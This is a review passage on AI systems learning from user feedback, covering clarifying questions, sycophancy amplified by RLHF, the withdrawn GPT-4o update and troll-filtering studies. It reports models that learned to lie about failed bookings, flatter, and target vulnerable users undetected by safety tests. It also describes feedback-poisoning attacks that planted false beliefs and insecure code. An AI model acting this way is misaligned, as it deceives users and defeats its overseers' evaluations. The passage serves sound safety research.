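*Grounding Gaps* also tested which stage of training affects when a model asks questions. The team trained an open model, Mistral 7B, by supervised fine-tuning and then by preference optimisation, and saved ten versions during each stage. Fine-tuning had no consistent effect on whether the model asked at the same moments as people. During preference optimisation, agreement with people fell as training went on, with a correlation of −0.70 for follow-up questions and −0.78 for clarifying questions.

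For Mistral, this result mainly concerns timing. The model asked for clarification in 0.47% of its messages before preference optimisation and 0.93% after, a difference within the margin of error. Another set of models, trained on human feedback, became less likely to ask or acknowledge, and worse at choosing when to do so.

Preference data are a likely reason that language models guess instead of asking questions. In the synthetic preferences used to train Mistral, 13.8% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. Human raters have a similar reason to mark questions down. For example, a labeller might compare two answers to "When should I take my cake out?", one that says "after about 35 minutes" and one that asks how dark the user likes her crust. The question would lead to better advice one turn later, but the labeller never sees that advice,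 so the answer with a baking time looks more helpful. A reward model trained on many such choices learns to give questions low scores, and the language model learns to guess.

Telling a model to ask more questions doesn't make it ask them when people would. When Shaikh and colleagues added such instructions, GPT-3.5's follow-ups in emotional support rose from 10.8% to 42.3% of messages, far above the human rate. Its agreement with people about when to clarify became slightly worse than chance.

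### When people wrongly believe they were understood

Joyce Chai's group, which later built the robot that learned verbs by asking questions, studied what happens when a robot gives too little evidence of understanding. In *Collaborative Effort towards Common Ground in Situated Human-Robot Dialogue* (Chai, She and colleagues, 2014), 24 people each held four conversations with a small robot. Ten everyday objects stood on a table, and the person had to teach the robot the secret names of six of them. The researchers controlled how many of the objects the robot could recognise.

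In half the conversations, the robot only accepted or rejected what it heard, for example by saying "Got it" and pointing. In the other half, it also described what it saw, as in "Sure, the orange bottle is Eric." People believed they had taught the robot all six names in 31 of the 48 conversations without descriptions, but on average it had learned only about three. With descriptions, people believed they had taught it all six in 12 of 48.

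The descriptions seem to have exposed some of the mistakes that "Got it" hid, but not all of them, since even in those 12 conversations the robot had learned only 3.7 names on average. They also made the task harder to finish. The other 36 conversations ended because the robot had learned nothing new for three minutes. In repeat sessions, a person behind the scenes corrected the robot's language processing. Among the repeat sessions that people thought had succeeded, descriptions helped when the robot recognised few of the objects, with 4.5 names learned compared with 3.25 without descriptions.

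False common ground is a safety problem because it affects how closely people supervise a machine. Someone who knows that a robot hasn't understood can rephrase the order, watch what it does or switch it off. If she thinks it has understood, she leaves it to work unsupervised. The result may only be a spoilt cake, but an agent that misunderstands which files to delete can do lasting damage before anyone checks.

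Clarifying questions can create the same false confidence. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person then saw three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to fit the lock herself, follow her answer, and still recommend a lock that missed her one-week deadline.

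The people who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. But they spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were especially likely to accept an error when a question had covered that part of the decision. The recommendations they received were also better tailored to them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the tailoring.

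The robot's descriptions reduced false confidence, while the assistant's questions increased it. This is probably because a description gives people something to check. After asking about the crust, a kitchen assistant should repeat the whole plan, including the parts it hadn't asked about.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

If single-answer ratings miss the value of a question, training can reward what happens later instead. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, do this with simulated users:

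1. The language model writes possible replies to a user's message.
2. For each reply, GPT-4o-mini plays the user, who has a goal that the model can't see, and the conversation continues for a few turns.
3. The software scores each conversation on its outcome.
4. Training makes the replies that led to higher average scores more likely.

The score is:

R = task success + interactivity − min(λ × number of tokens, 1)

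Task success might mean that the finished program works. A judge model rates interactivity from 0 to 1, and λ sets how heavily the system is penalized for making the user read and write a lot.

In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model writes it at once and adds steps the user didn't request, such as removing common words. A judge of single answers rated this reply above one that first asked what the user wanted. The reply that asked first scored higher over the whole conversation because it led to a program that worked.

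The team trained Llama-3.1-8B and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, and the share of programs that worked rose from 11% to 13%. These absolute gains are modest; the paper's headline gain of 18.5% is relative. In a study where 201 people wrote documents with one of three assistants, those using the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than those using the original Llama.

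The researchers also tested the models on questions that were either ambiguous or clear, without training them for this task.

| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after CollabLLM training | 52.8% | 27.7% |

The trained model distinguished the two kinds better than the other models did, but it still asked a needless question more than a quarter of the time. Rewarding interactivity may have encouraged it to ask questions whether or not it needed the answers.

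Simulated users are also more helpful than real ones. Tang and colleagues compared replies to an agent that had just submitted a wrong plan. In 43% of their replies, people left out the fact that would have corrected the plan, while an ordinary simulated user left it out in 7%. A model trained with simulated users may learn to rely on help that people often don't give.

### Do agents ask before they act?

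Tests from 2026 measure whether agents ask questions when given the chance. Ask2Decide has 43 planning tasks in which a person, or a simulated stand-in, knows facts missing from the agent's records, such as that one driver must return by 10:00. The tasks also include irrelevant facts that resemble many of the relevant ones, such as a return time for another vehicle that doesn't change the best plan.

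When four leading models received all the facts at the start, 5% to 28% of their first plans were impossible to carry out. When they had to ask for the facts, this rose to between 58% and 98%. They uncovered 39% to 52% of the relevant facts and 32% to 41% of similar but irrelevant ones, so their questions targeted the relevant facts only slightly better than chance. The person in the test may not answer "any other constraints?", though a real dispatcher probably would, so the test is harsher than real life in this respect.

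*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) found a similar gap. With all the missing information supplied, models solved 86% to 91% of database tasks and 64% to 88% of software tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide whether to ask a person, the best model solved 38% of the database tasks and 12% of the software tasks. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed 62 simulated science tasks when part of the instructions was missing, though it had completed them with the full instructions. It could have asked for the missing part, but in 59 of those tasks it asked nothing. This count covers only failures, so it doesn't show how often the model asks in general.

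Missing permissions are more serious than missing preferences. *AM-Bench* (2026) found that agents seldom asked when the limits on a task were unclear. It advises users to state, for example, whether an agent allowed to read a report may also open the records behind it. An agent that wrongly assumes it has permission will have looked at the records before anyone can object.

Training can make a model better at deciding when to ask for clarification. *CLEAT* (2026) reports a model that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether a question was needed 84% of the time overall. These results don't establish whether the improvement carries over to long tasks in which the system has real permissions.

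### Would better guessing serve users more?

Some people would rather have an assistant that guesses well than one that keeps asking questions, and some evidence supports this preference. In the CollabLLM study, the model that was only prompted to ask questions took longer to use than the trained one, and one participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". Even the trained model asked a user to repeat information she had already given. If the assistant stored a note that the woman likes a dark crust, it would not need to ask her next time.

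But she has to tell somebody once, because even a system that is very good at guessing cannot work out that a particular driver must be back by 10:00. Users can correct a bad guess afterwards, and their corrections can help train the model, but they come too late to save a burnt cake or a deleted file. Even a system that guesses well needs to recognise when its guess is unreliable and a mistake would be serious.

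A system can also state its assumption instead of asking or guessing silently. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts agents' responses to vague requests into three kinds: the agent asks, it states an assumption and goes ahead, or it shows no sign of noticing that anything is missing. If the system says "I'll take it out when the top is nearly chocolate," the woman needs only a moment to listen, and she can object if she is still in the room. This works only for assumptions the system has noticed, so it wouldn't help when an agent plans a driver's route without considering when he has to be back.

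## Whether learning from approval teaches flattery and manipulation

In the smart-lock experiment, people who had answered an assistant's questions were happier with its advice and accepted more of its mistakes. Training the assistant on their satisfaction would have rewarded those mistakes along with the good advice. The main safety objection to learning from the people a system talks to is that training for approval teaches the system what pleases people, which can differ from what is true or good for them.

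Suppose the woman with the cake asks an assistant whether she should quit her job and open a bakery. She will probably give a thumbs-up to "Go for it, your cakes are wonderful!" An estimate of how many cakes she would have to sell each week to pay the rent would help her more, but it may please her less. Giving the first answer because it pleases her is sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Feedback gaming is the wider problem of winning good ratings by influencing or deceiving the person who gives them. An assistant that falsely tells her it has ordered the flour is gaming her feedback, even if it never flatters her.

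### What people's choices reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave an argument a warmer review if the user said she liked it. If she credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, they often repeated her mistake, even though they could name the right poet when asked. When she objected to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", they often apologised, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

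To find out whether human feedback encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of crowdworkers' choices. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. But no single feature changed an answer's chances of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

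People may also choose a flattering answer because they can't tell that it is wrong. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote answers that either corrected them or convincingly agreed. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model behind Claude 2 preferred the agreeing answer to a helpful correction 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, though they were judging answers to beliefs presented as someone else's. The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts.

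A mild preference for agreement can still have a large effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of RLHF in which training changes the probability of each answer as follows:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z

Here π₀ is the probability of answer y to request x before this training, r is the answer's reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. β measures how strongly the training favours high-reward answers.

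Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time, and agreeing always earns 1 more point of reward than correcting the user. After training, the model will agree 54% of the time if β is 1 and 76% if β is 2. If corrections earned the extra point instead, agreement would fall to 14% with β at 1. The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. If it agreed only 1% of the time, rewarding agreement with β at 1 would raise that to less than 3%.

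Shapira and colleagues then tested whether publicly available reward models give higher scores to replies that agree with a user's mistake or to replies that correct it. They wrote questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, then generated and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring reply from increasingly large samples made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Human feedback can therefore reduce sycophancy on many questions while increasing it on others.

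They also conjecture that the problem is worse when people rate answers to their own questions, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. They didn't test this, but it matters for learning from conversation, where the person giving feedback is usually the person who asked.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge how far each answer in three collections of human choices agreed with the user, and whether the user was right. The table shows how often people chose the answer that agreed more with the user, minus how often they chose the one that agreed less.

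| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6 points | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Much of the overall preference was for agreeing with people who were right, which isn't sycophancy. The 23.4 points for Chatbot Arena are more worrying, because real users vote there on competing models' answers. That result fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, but the collections also differ in their questions and answers, so it isn't a clean test of it.

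### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o whose training relied more on live users' approval. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

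In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

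OpenAI's tests before the launch had looked good, but none of them specifically tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. The company judges such user trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they can't be expected to catch a model that has become too good at winning users' approval.

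The episode is weaker evidence about thumbs-up data than people often assume, because OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent information. The company called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

### Why flattering a few people can pay

Because flattery annoys many people, users' ratings may discourage it overall but still leave an incentive to flatter a minority. In an invented example, honest answers win approval from 70% of all users. Flattery wins approval from 95% of a vulnerable group that makes up 2% of users, but from only 40% of everyone else.

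| Behaviour | Vulnerable 2% | Other 98% | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.95 × 0 + 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.700 |
| Flatters everyone | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.411 |
| Flatters only the vulnerable | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.705 |

An honest system gets 70% approval from the vulnerable group, as it does from everyone else, while flattery would get 95% from that group. Flattering everyone does far worse than honesty. Flattering only the vulnerable beats honesty by half a percentage point, or one extra thumbs-up in every 200 conversations. An A/B test would need about 130,000 ratings of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Training can pick it up more easily, because the difference is 25 percentage points in conversations with vulnerable users.

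The system has to recognise these users, because flattering a vulnerable user gains 0.25 on average, while flattering anyone else loses 0.30. Flattery therefore produces an expected gain only if the chance that the user is vulnerable is above 0.30/0.55, or about 55%. Any information the system can read about a user makes that chance easier to judge.

### Learning to lie about a booking

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training would find such strategies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be safe, and repeated these steps:

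1. The model talks with simulated users, whose part another language model plays.
2. The simulated users rate the conversations, and the software labels the best as thumbs-up and the worst as thumbs-down.
3. Training makes answers with a thumbs-up more likely and answers with a thumbs-down less likely.
4. The updated model talks with more users.

The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), suits this data because it needs only a good or bad label for each answer rather than a comparison of two answers. The researchers tried it in four settings.

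| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking | A booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | To hide the failure |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
| Politics | The user's question reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

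In the booking setting, users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted that the tool had failed, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it acted as if it had never tried to book, or asked whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. A user who believes she has a ticket gives a thumbs-up and may not discover the truth until long after her rating has entered the training data.

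These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so the effect was not limited to one small model.

At first every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, especially in therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it. Each user had a short background, which made the 2% seem gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others seem able to make their own decisions. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave the others appropriate advice, even when two users' descriptions were almost identical except for these traits. The researchers report that the result also held when the backgrounds didn't say that the vulnerable users were gullible.

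The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. The model nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. This finding comes from an informal reading of examples, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer.

The researchers simulated all the users and set them up to reward harm, so the experiments don't show how many real people would do the same. But if such people exist and the conversation reveals who they are, a model can learn through training to identify and exploit them. Paid annotators are harder to exploit individually, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. This advantage disappears when the user is the rater, as the conversational view proposes.

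### Safeguards that hid the problem

One of the two kinds of safeguard Williams and colleagues tried was to mix ordinary safety training data into every round. Even when it made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour didn't fall by much. But the models did better on standard safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the safeguard was working.

The other approach was to have GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and remove harmful ones from the training data. The researchers tried several versions, including one that used written principles and one that used the harmful answers as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best. In therapy and politics it caught most of the obviously harmful answers, but the model being trained could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline cases that got through.

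Filtering had a different effect on bookings. The model stopped learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, and learned to talk users out of booking instead. Users will eventually discover that they have no ticket, but they may never suspect anything if the model persuades them to stay at home because of the weather.

The manipulative models also scored only slightly worse than the original model on two existing tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the difference disappeared. General tests seldom contain the cues that trigger targeted behaviour. Developers are more likely to find it in conversations like those used for training, but GPT-4o-mini missed much of the subtler manipulation even there.

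### Whether preference training is to blame

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) present the best evidence against the charge in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They ran three tests of sycophancy on three open models, testing every copy that the developers had released, one from each stage of training.

SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when the user argues against it. In the opinion test, users describe themselves and their views, then ask which of two positions the model supports. ELEPHANT measures sycophancy in personal advice, such as validating the user's feelings or accepting a doubtful premise. The table shows percentages, and higher scores mean more sycophancy. After preference training, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 were also trained on tasks with checkable answers.

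| Test | Model | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
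| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every comparison, the sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. One of the largest later increases, 11.7 points on OLMo's opinion test, came from the stage that used questions with checkable answers, where people's approval wasn't the reward.

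The 92% figure somewhat understates the effect of preference training, because a model that agreed and disagreed equally often would score 50% on the opinion test, not zero. Measured from 50%, Tülu 3 already had 83% of its later sycophancy after supervised fine-tuning, before preference training.

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They compared the models' internal activity when they gave agreeing and disagreeing answers, and used the average difference as a "sycophancy direction". They measured how strongly each collection of training text activated it. Fine-tuning data and preference data scored about the same on average, but the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. For each model, the four highest-scoring collections came from fine-tuning. Still, preferred answers scored higher than rejected ones in all three families, so the preference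 data leaned towards sycophancy.

These results suggest that a system can learn flattery from recorded text alone. The three models sided with the user's opinion more than 70% of the time before any fine-tuning. The results also fit Shapira and colleagues' formula, in which preference training multiplies whatever tendency the model already has.

The study provides less evidence about live users. Its main results don't separate preferences expressed by people from those supplied by language models, which developers often use because they are cheaper. To the extent that models supplied the preferences, the results can't show what human approval teaches. Each model studied also went through one stage of preference training, whereas Williams and colleagues repeatedly trained theirs on users' ratings.

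Human approval may also have influenced the models earlier, because leading commercial models, which had been through preference training, generated a sizeable part of the fine-tuning data. Yang and colleagues couldn't trace that influence, and they note that their small models may not be typical of larger ones.

### What a stored profile changes

Giving a system information about its user can make it more sycophantic without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages designed to invite agreement with doubtful claims. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Using a different person's profile instead made little difference.

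The profile added 3.87 points instead of 6.97 when a long conversation about science and mathematics separated it from the message. The researchers suggest that assistants might leave profiles out when a question calls for factual correction, but they didn't test such a system, and their users were invented.

The risk of flattery complicates the case for keeping notes on what a user says. A note that the woman likes a dark crust helps when she asks about baking times, but a note that she has always dreamed of owning a bakery could make the assistant too encouraging when she asks whether her figures are realistic.

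### Whether corrections in words are safer

A correction in words shows what was wrong and can also give a developer something to check. If the woman writes "you told me the flour was on its way, but the shop has no record of the order", the developer can compare her complaint with the shop's records and train the model not to make such claims.

Written feedback helps only if the user knows that something is wrong. A user who believes a false booking confirmation will probably write "Great, thanks!", which rewards the lie just as a thumbs-up would.

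The user can also be wrong. In one of Sharma and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020. When the user doubted this, it apologised and changed its answer to India. SDPO trains a model towards the answer it would have given if it had already seen the user's reply, so training on that exchange could teach the model to name India to the next person who asks. Mistaken feedback in words would then do as much harm as an undeserved thumbs-down.

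Corrections are therefore safest on matters where the user is the authority. The woman knows best how dark she likes her crust, but if she insists that a hot tin won't mark a wooden table, the assistant needs other evidence before it learns from her claim. None of these experiments trained one model on worded corrections and another on ratings alone from the same users, so the claim that worded corrections are safer rests mainly on argument.

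### What flattery does to users

People's ratings may not discourage flattery, because people don't seem to notice when it harms them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that participants who got sycophantic advice about a conflict with another person were less willing to try to repair it. Yet in two studies, people rated the sycophantic model's answers as better, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

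One possible reason, suggested by further analysis, is that the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their perspective. Someone who never hears the other side has no obvious reason to rate the advice lower. The study is stronger evidence about people's ratings than about their friendships, because people don't always do what they say they are willing to do.

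Yang and colleagues cite other studies, which report that sycophantic models misled beginners who were trying to solve problems and made people's attitudes more extreme and overconfident. Overconfidence is especially a problem for a system that learns from its users, because someone surer of a mistake is likely to defend it more firmly in their next reply.

### Remedies

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that would stop preference training from making the model more sycophantic. In the example where agreement earned 1 extra point, the penalty is also 1, and the model still agrees 30% of the time. They didn't test the penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a similar one reduced sycophancy when software picked the best of several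 answers.

The penalty requires a reliable way to recognise both false beliefs and agreement with them, and training may exploit any errors in that recognition. It also does not reduce the original 30%, which is most of the problem if Yang and colleagues are right that most sycophancy appears earlier in training.

Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't automatically reduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony told the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model on each of 20 such sets of instructions, and on 20 sets that favoured the opposite of each value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the first kind and 36.9% with the second, compared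 with 37.9% for neutral instructions. The researchers had chosen values likely to encourage sycophancy, yet favouring the opposite values lowered it by only about one point from neutral.

Changing a model's internal activity had a larger effect in one small test. Yang and colleagues pushed their three models' activity away from the sycophancy direction while the models answered 20 questions based on mistaken beliefs. On a 100-point scale, OLMo 3's average sycophancy score fell from 27.2 to 16.2, and its answers stayed about as coherent. The other two models' scores fell by five or six points, which could be chance. The researchers ran the test to check that they had found the right direction, and didn't test whether the models remained useful in other ways.

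OpenAI's remedies mostly concerned its own procedures. It promised to test models for sycophancy before release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when users' ratings are good. It also said it would change how it collects feedback to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

Later feedback would help with some kinds of deception. If the booking assistant's users rated it after their trips instead of straight after the conversation, a false confirmation would earn a very bad rating. Later feedback would help less with the conflicts that Cheng and colleagues studied, because a user who never makes up with her friend may go on thinking the assistant gave her good advice.

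## Whether a system that learns from the public can be protected from bad teachers

People who reward flattery mislead a system without meaning harm. Others deliberately give it false or hostile feedback to teach it something wrong, which is called feedback poisoning. The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took offline within 16 hours because it was posting racist and sexist messages.

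### What happened to Tay

Microsoft aimed its chatbot Tay at Americans aged 18 to 24 and promised on the bot's official site that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (Snopes, *the saga of twitter bot tay*, 2016). A Microsoft spokesperson later blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's ability to comment (eWeek, *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*). Two days after the launch, the company apologised in a blog post, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016).

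Tay may not have learned much of what it posted, although people often cite it as proof that the public will corrupt a machine that learns from them. Walker (2016) reports that Tay would post any text a user gave it after the words "repeat after me". A program doesn't learn a sentence by copying it on request. Because Tay's posts were public, one user's words could reach everybody without changing Tay.

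Copying doesn't explain everything Tay said. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, Tay learned to speak from anonymised public data and text by professional comedians, so the denial could have come from that material or from that day's users. Outsiders still can't tell whether Tay changed its weights, stored users' phrases or only reused text from the current exchange. This makes Tay a poor example of corrupted learning, though it is a good example of careless deployment.

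Microsoft's similar chatbot in China, Xiaoice, had reportedly held more than 40 million conversations without a major incident. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) mention the two bots as a sign that trolls behave differently in different places. A defence that works in one place may therefore fail in another.

### Collecting lessons before using them

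Meta released its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to American adults in August 2022, partly to collect conversations and ratings for later training. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, call this continual learning, but explain in a footnote that they would retrain the model in large batches rather than update it during use. The delay gave them time to inspect what people had tried to teach it.

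*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed 227,637 of these conversations. It classed a conversation as adversarial if software had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and about a quarter met that threshold. Crowdworkers judged 23% of people's messages in those conversations inappropriate, compared with 4.8% in the rest.

When hostile users liked a reply, crowdworkers agreed that it was good 80.9% of the time, compared with 91.7% for other users. Someone who insults a chatbot may still rate it honestly, so throwing out all feedback from hostile users would discard many useful ratings.

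The researchers then trained a small version of BlenderBot 3 on the data in several ways. The table shows how many of its replies a reward model classified as good.

| Added training data | Good replies |
|---|---|
| None | 83.3% |
| Everything users wrote | 79.0% |
| Everything the bot wrote | 84.2% |
| Bot replies, with users' own ratings | 85.1% |
| Bot replies, rated by a model trained on users' ratings | 89.5% |
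| Bot replies, rated by a model also trained on crowdworkers' ratings and safety data | 90.4% |

A system can evidently learn something useful from a public that includes many trolls. The bot got worse when it imitated the public but improved when it learned which replies people liked. Most of the improvement came after a reward model had extended the ratings to unrated replies and smoothed out some of the errors. The last row has an advantage, because the same reward model supplied the labels and the final scores. But people rated 94.4% of the replies from the full-sized successor, BlenderBot 3x, as good, compared with 85.3% for the original.

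### Telling helpers from trolls

Ju and colleagues tested ways to find the trolls automatically. Their learner was a program that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, and its teachers were simulated users who each supplied about ten labelled messages. Helpers labelled everything correctly. Ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The most successful method worked like this:

1. The software divides the messages into several parts and trains a model on all but one of them.
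2. That model predicts the labels in the part it hasn't seen. The software repeats this until every message has a prediction.
3. If a user's labels disagree with the predictions too often, the software discards everything from that user.
4. It also discards individual labels that disagree with the predictions, whoever they came from.
5. It trains the final classifier on what remains.

The table shows the final classifier's error rate. Half of the users were trolls in every column except the first. "Gaslight trolls" supply only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise, and mark them all as safe.

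| Method | Helpers only | Ordinary trolls | Trolls who mark everything safe | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Discard suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Discard suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 20% | 38% |
| Discard both | 5% | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| Combined score | 4% | 15% | 17% | 30% |
| Discard exactly the false labels | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

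Looking at a user's whole record helps because trolls tend to offend repeatedly. The combined score makes this gradual:

score = α · f(label) + (1 − α) · (average f of the user's other labels)

Here f is the probability that the model gives to the label the user chose, and α sets how much weight that label gets relative to the user's record. Suppose a user marks a message as safe and the model gives "safe" a probability of only 0.3. With α at 0.5, the score is 0.6 if the user's other labels have an average probability of 0.9, and 0.25 if their average is 0.2. A cut-off of 0.5 would keep the label in the first case and discard it in the second.

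Even when filtering works, it discards correct labels along with false ones. Against ordinary trolls, the method that discards both caught 83% of the false labels, but only 54% of what it discarded was false. In a set of 200 labels with 80 false ones, that means removing about 66 false labels and 57 correct ones, or nearly half of the correct labels from helpers and trolls.

Every method failed against gaslight trolls, and most filters did worse than no filter. Ju and colleagues suggest this was partly because the training data contained no correctly labelled messages of the same difficult kind, so nothing in it contradicted the trolls. They filtered only once and leave open whether errors would build up or correct themselves if a system kept learning from its own filtered data.

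The gain was smaller on real data. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on BlenderBot 3 users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it matched crowdworkers' judgements 80.7% of the time. Removing suspicious users raised this to 82.0%. Training instead on about 23,000 crowdworker ratings gave 88.8%, though crowdworkers had also supplied the test's answers.

### What a few hundred ratings can do

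Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether an ordinary user could plant a false lesson in a model's shared weights, where it would affect every user. The attacker could write requests and rate the replies, but couldn't write the replies or touch the training system. The researchers mixed the attacker's ratings with ordinary feedback and used them to train Zephyr-7B, a small open model. With 200 hostile ratings among 2,000, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal on up to 65% of two-option questions, compared with 5% before. Its score on a test of general knowledge barely changed, so a developer who watched only that score would have missed the attack.

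The attack was much less effective when the model had to answer in its own words. After training on up to 5,000 ratings, as many as 40% of them hostile, the model went back to its original answers about the invented animal. It took 5,000 hostile ratings out of 10,000 to make it give the false answer 16% of the time. But a similar attack that favoured programs with a security check switched off succeeded in 60% of the programs the model wrote. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to strengthen something a model already does than to teach it something new. If so, trolls would find it harder to convince an assistant that hot tins are harmless than to make it recommend walking to the car wash more often.

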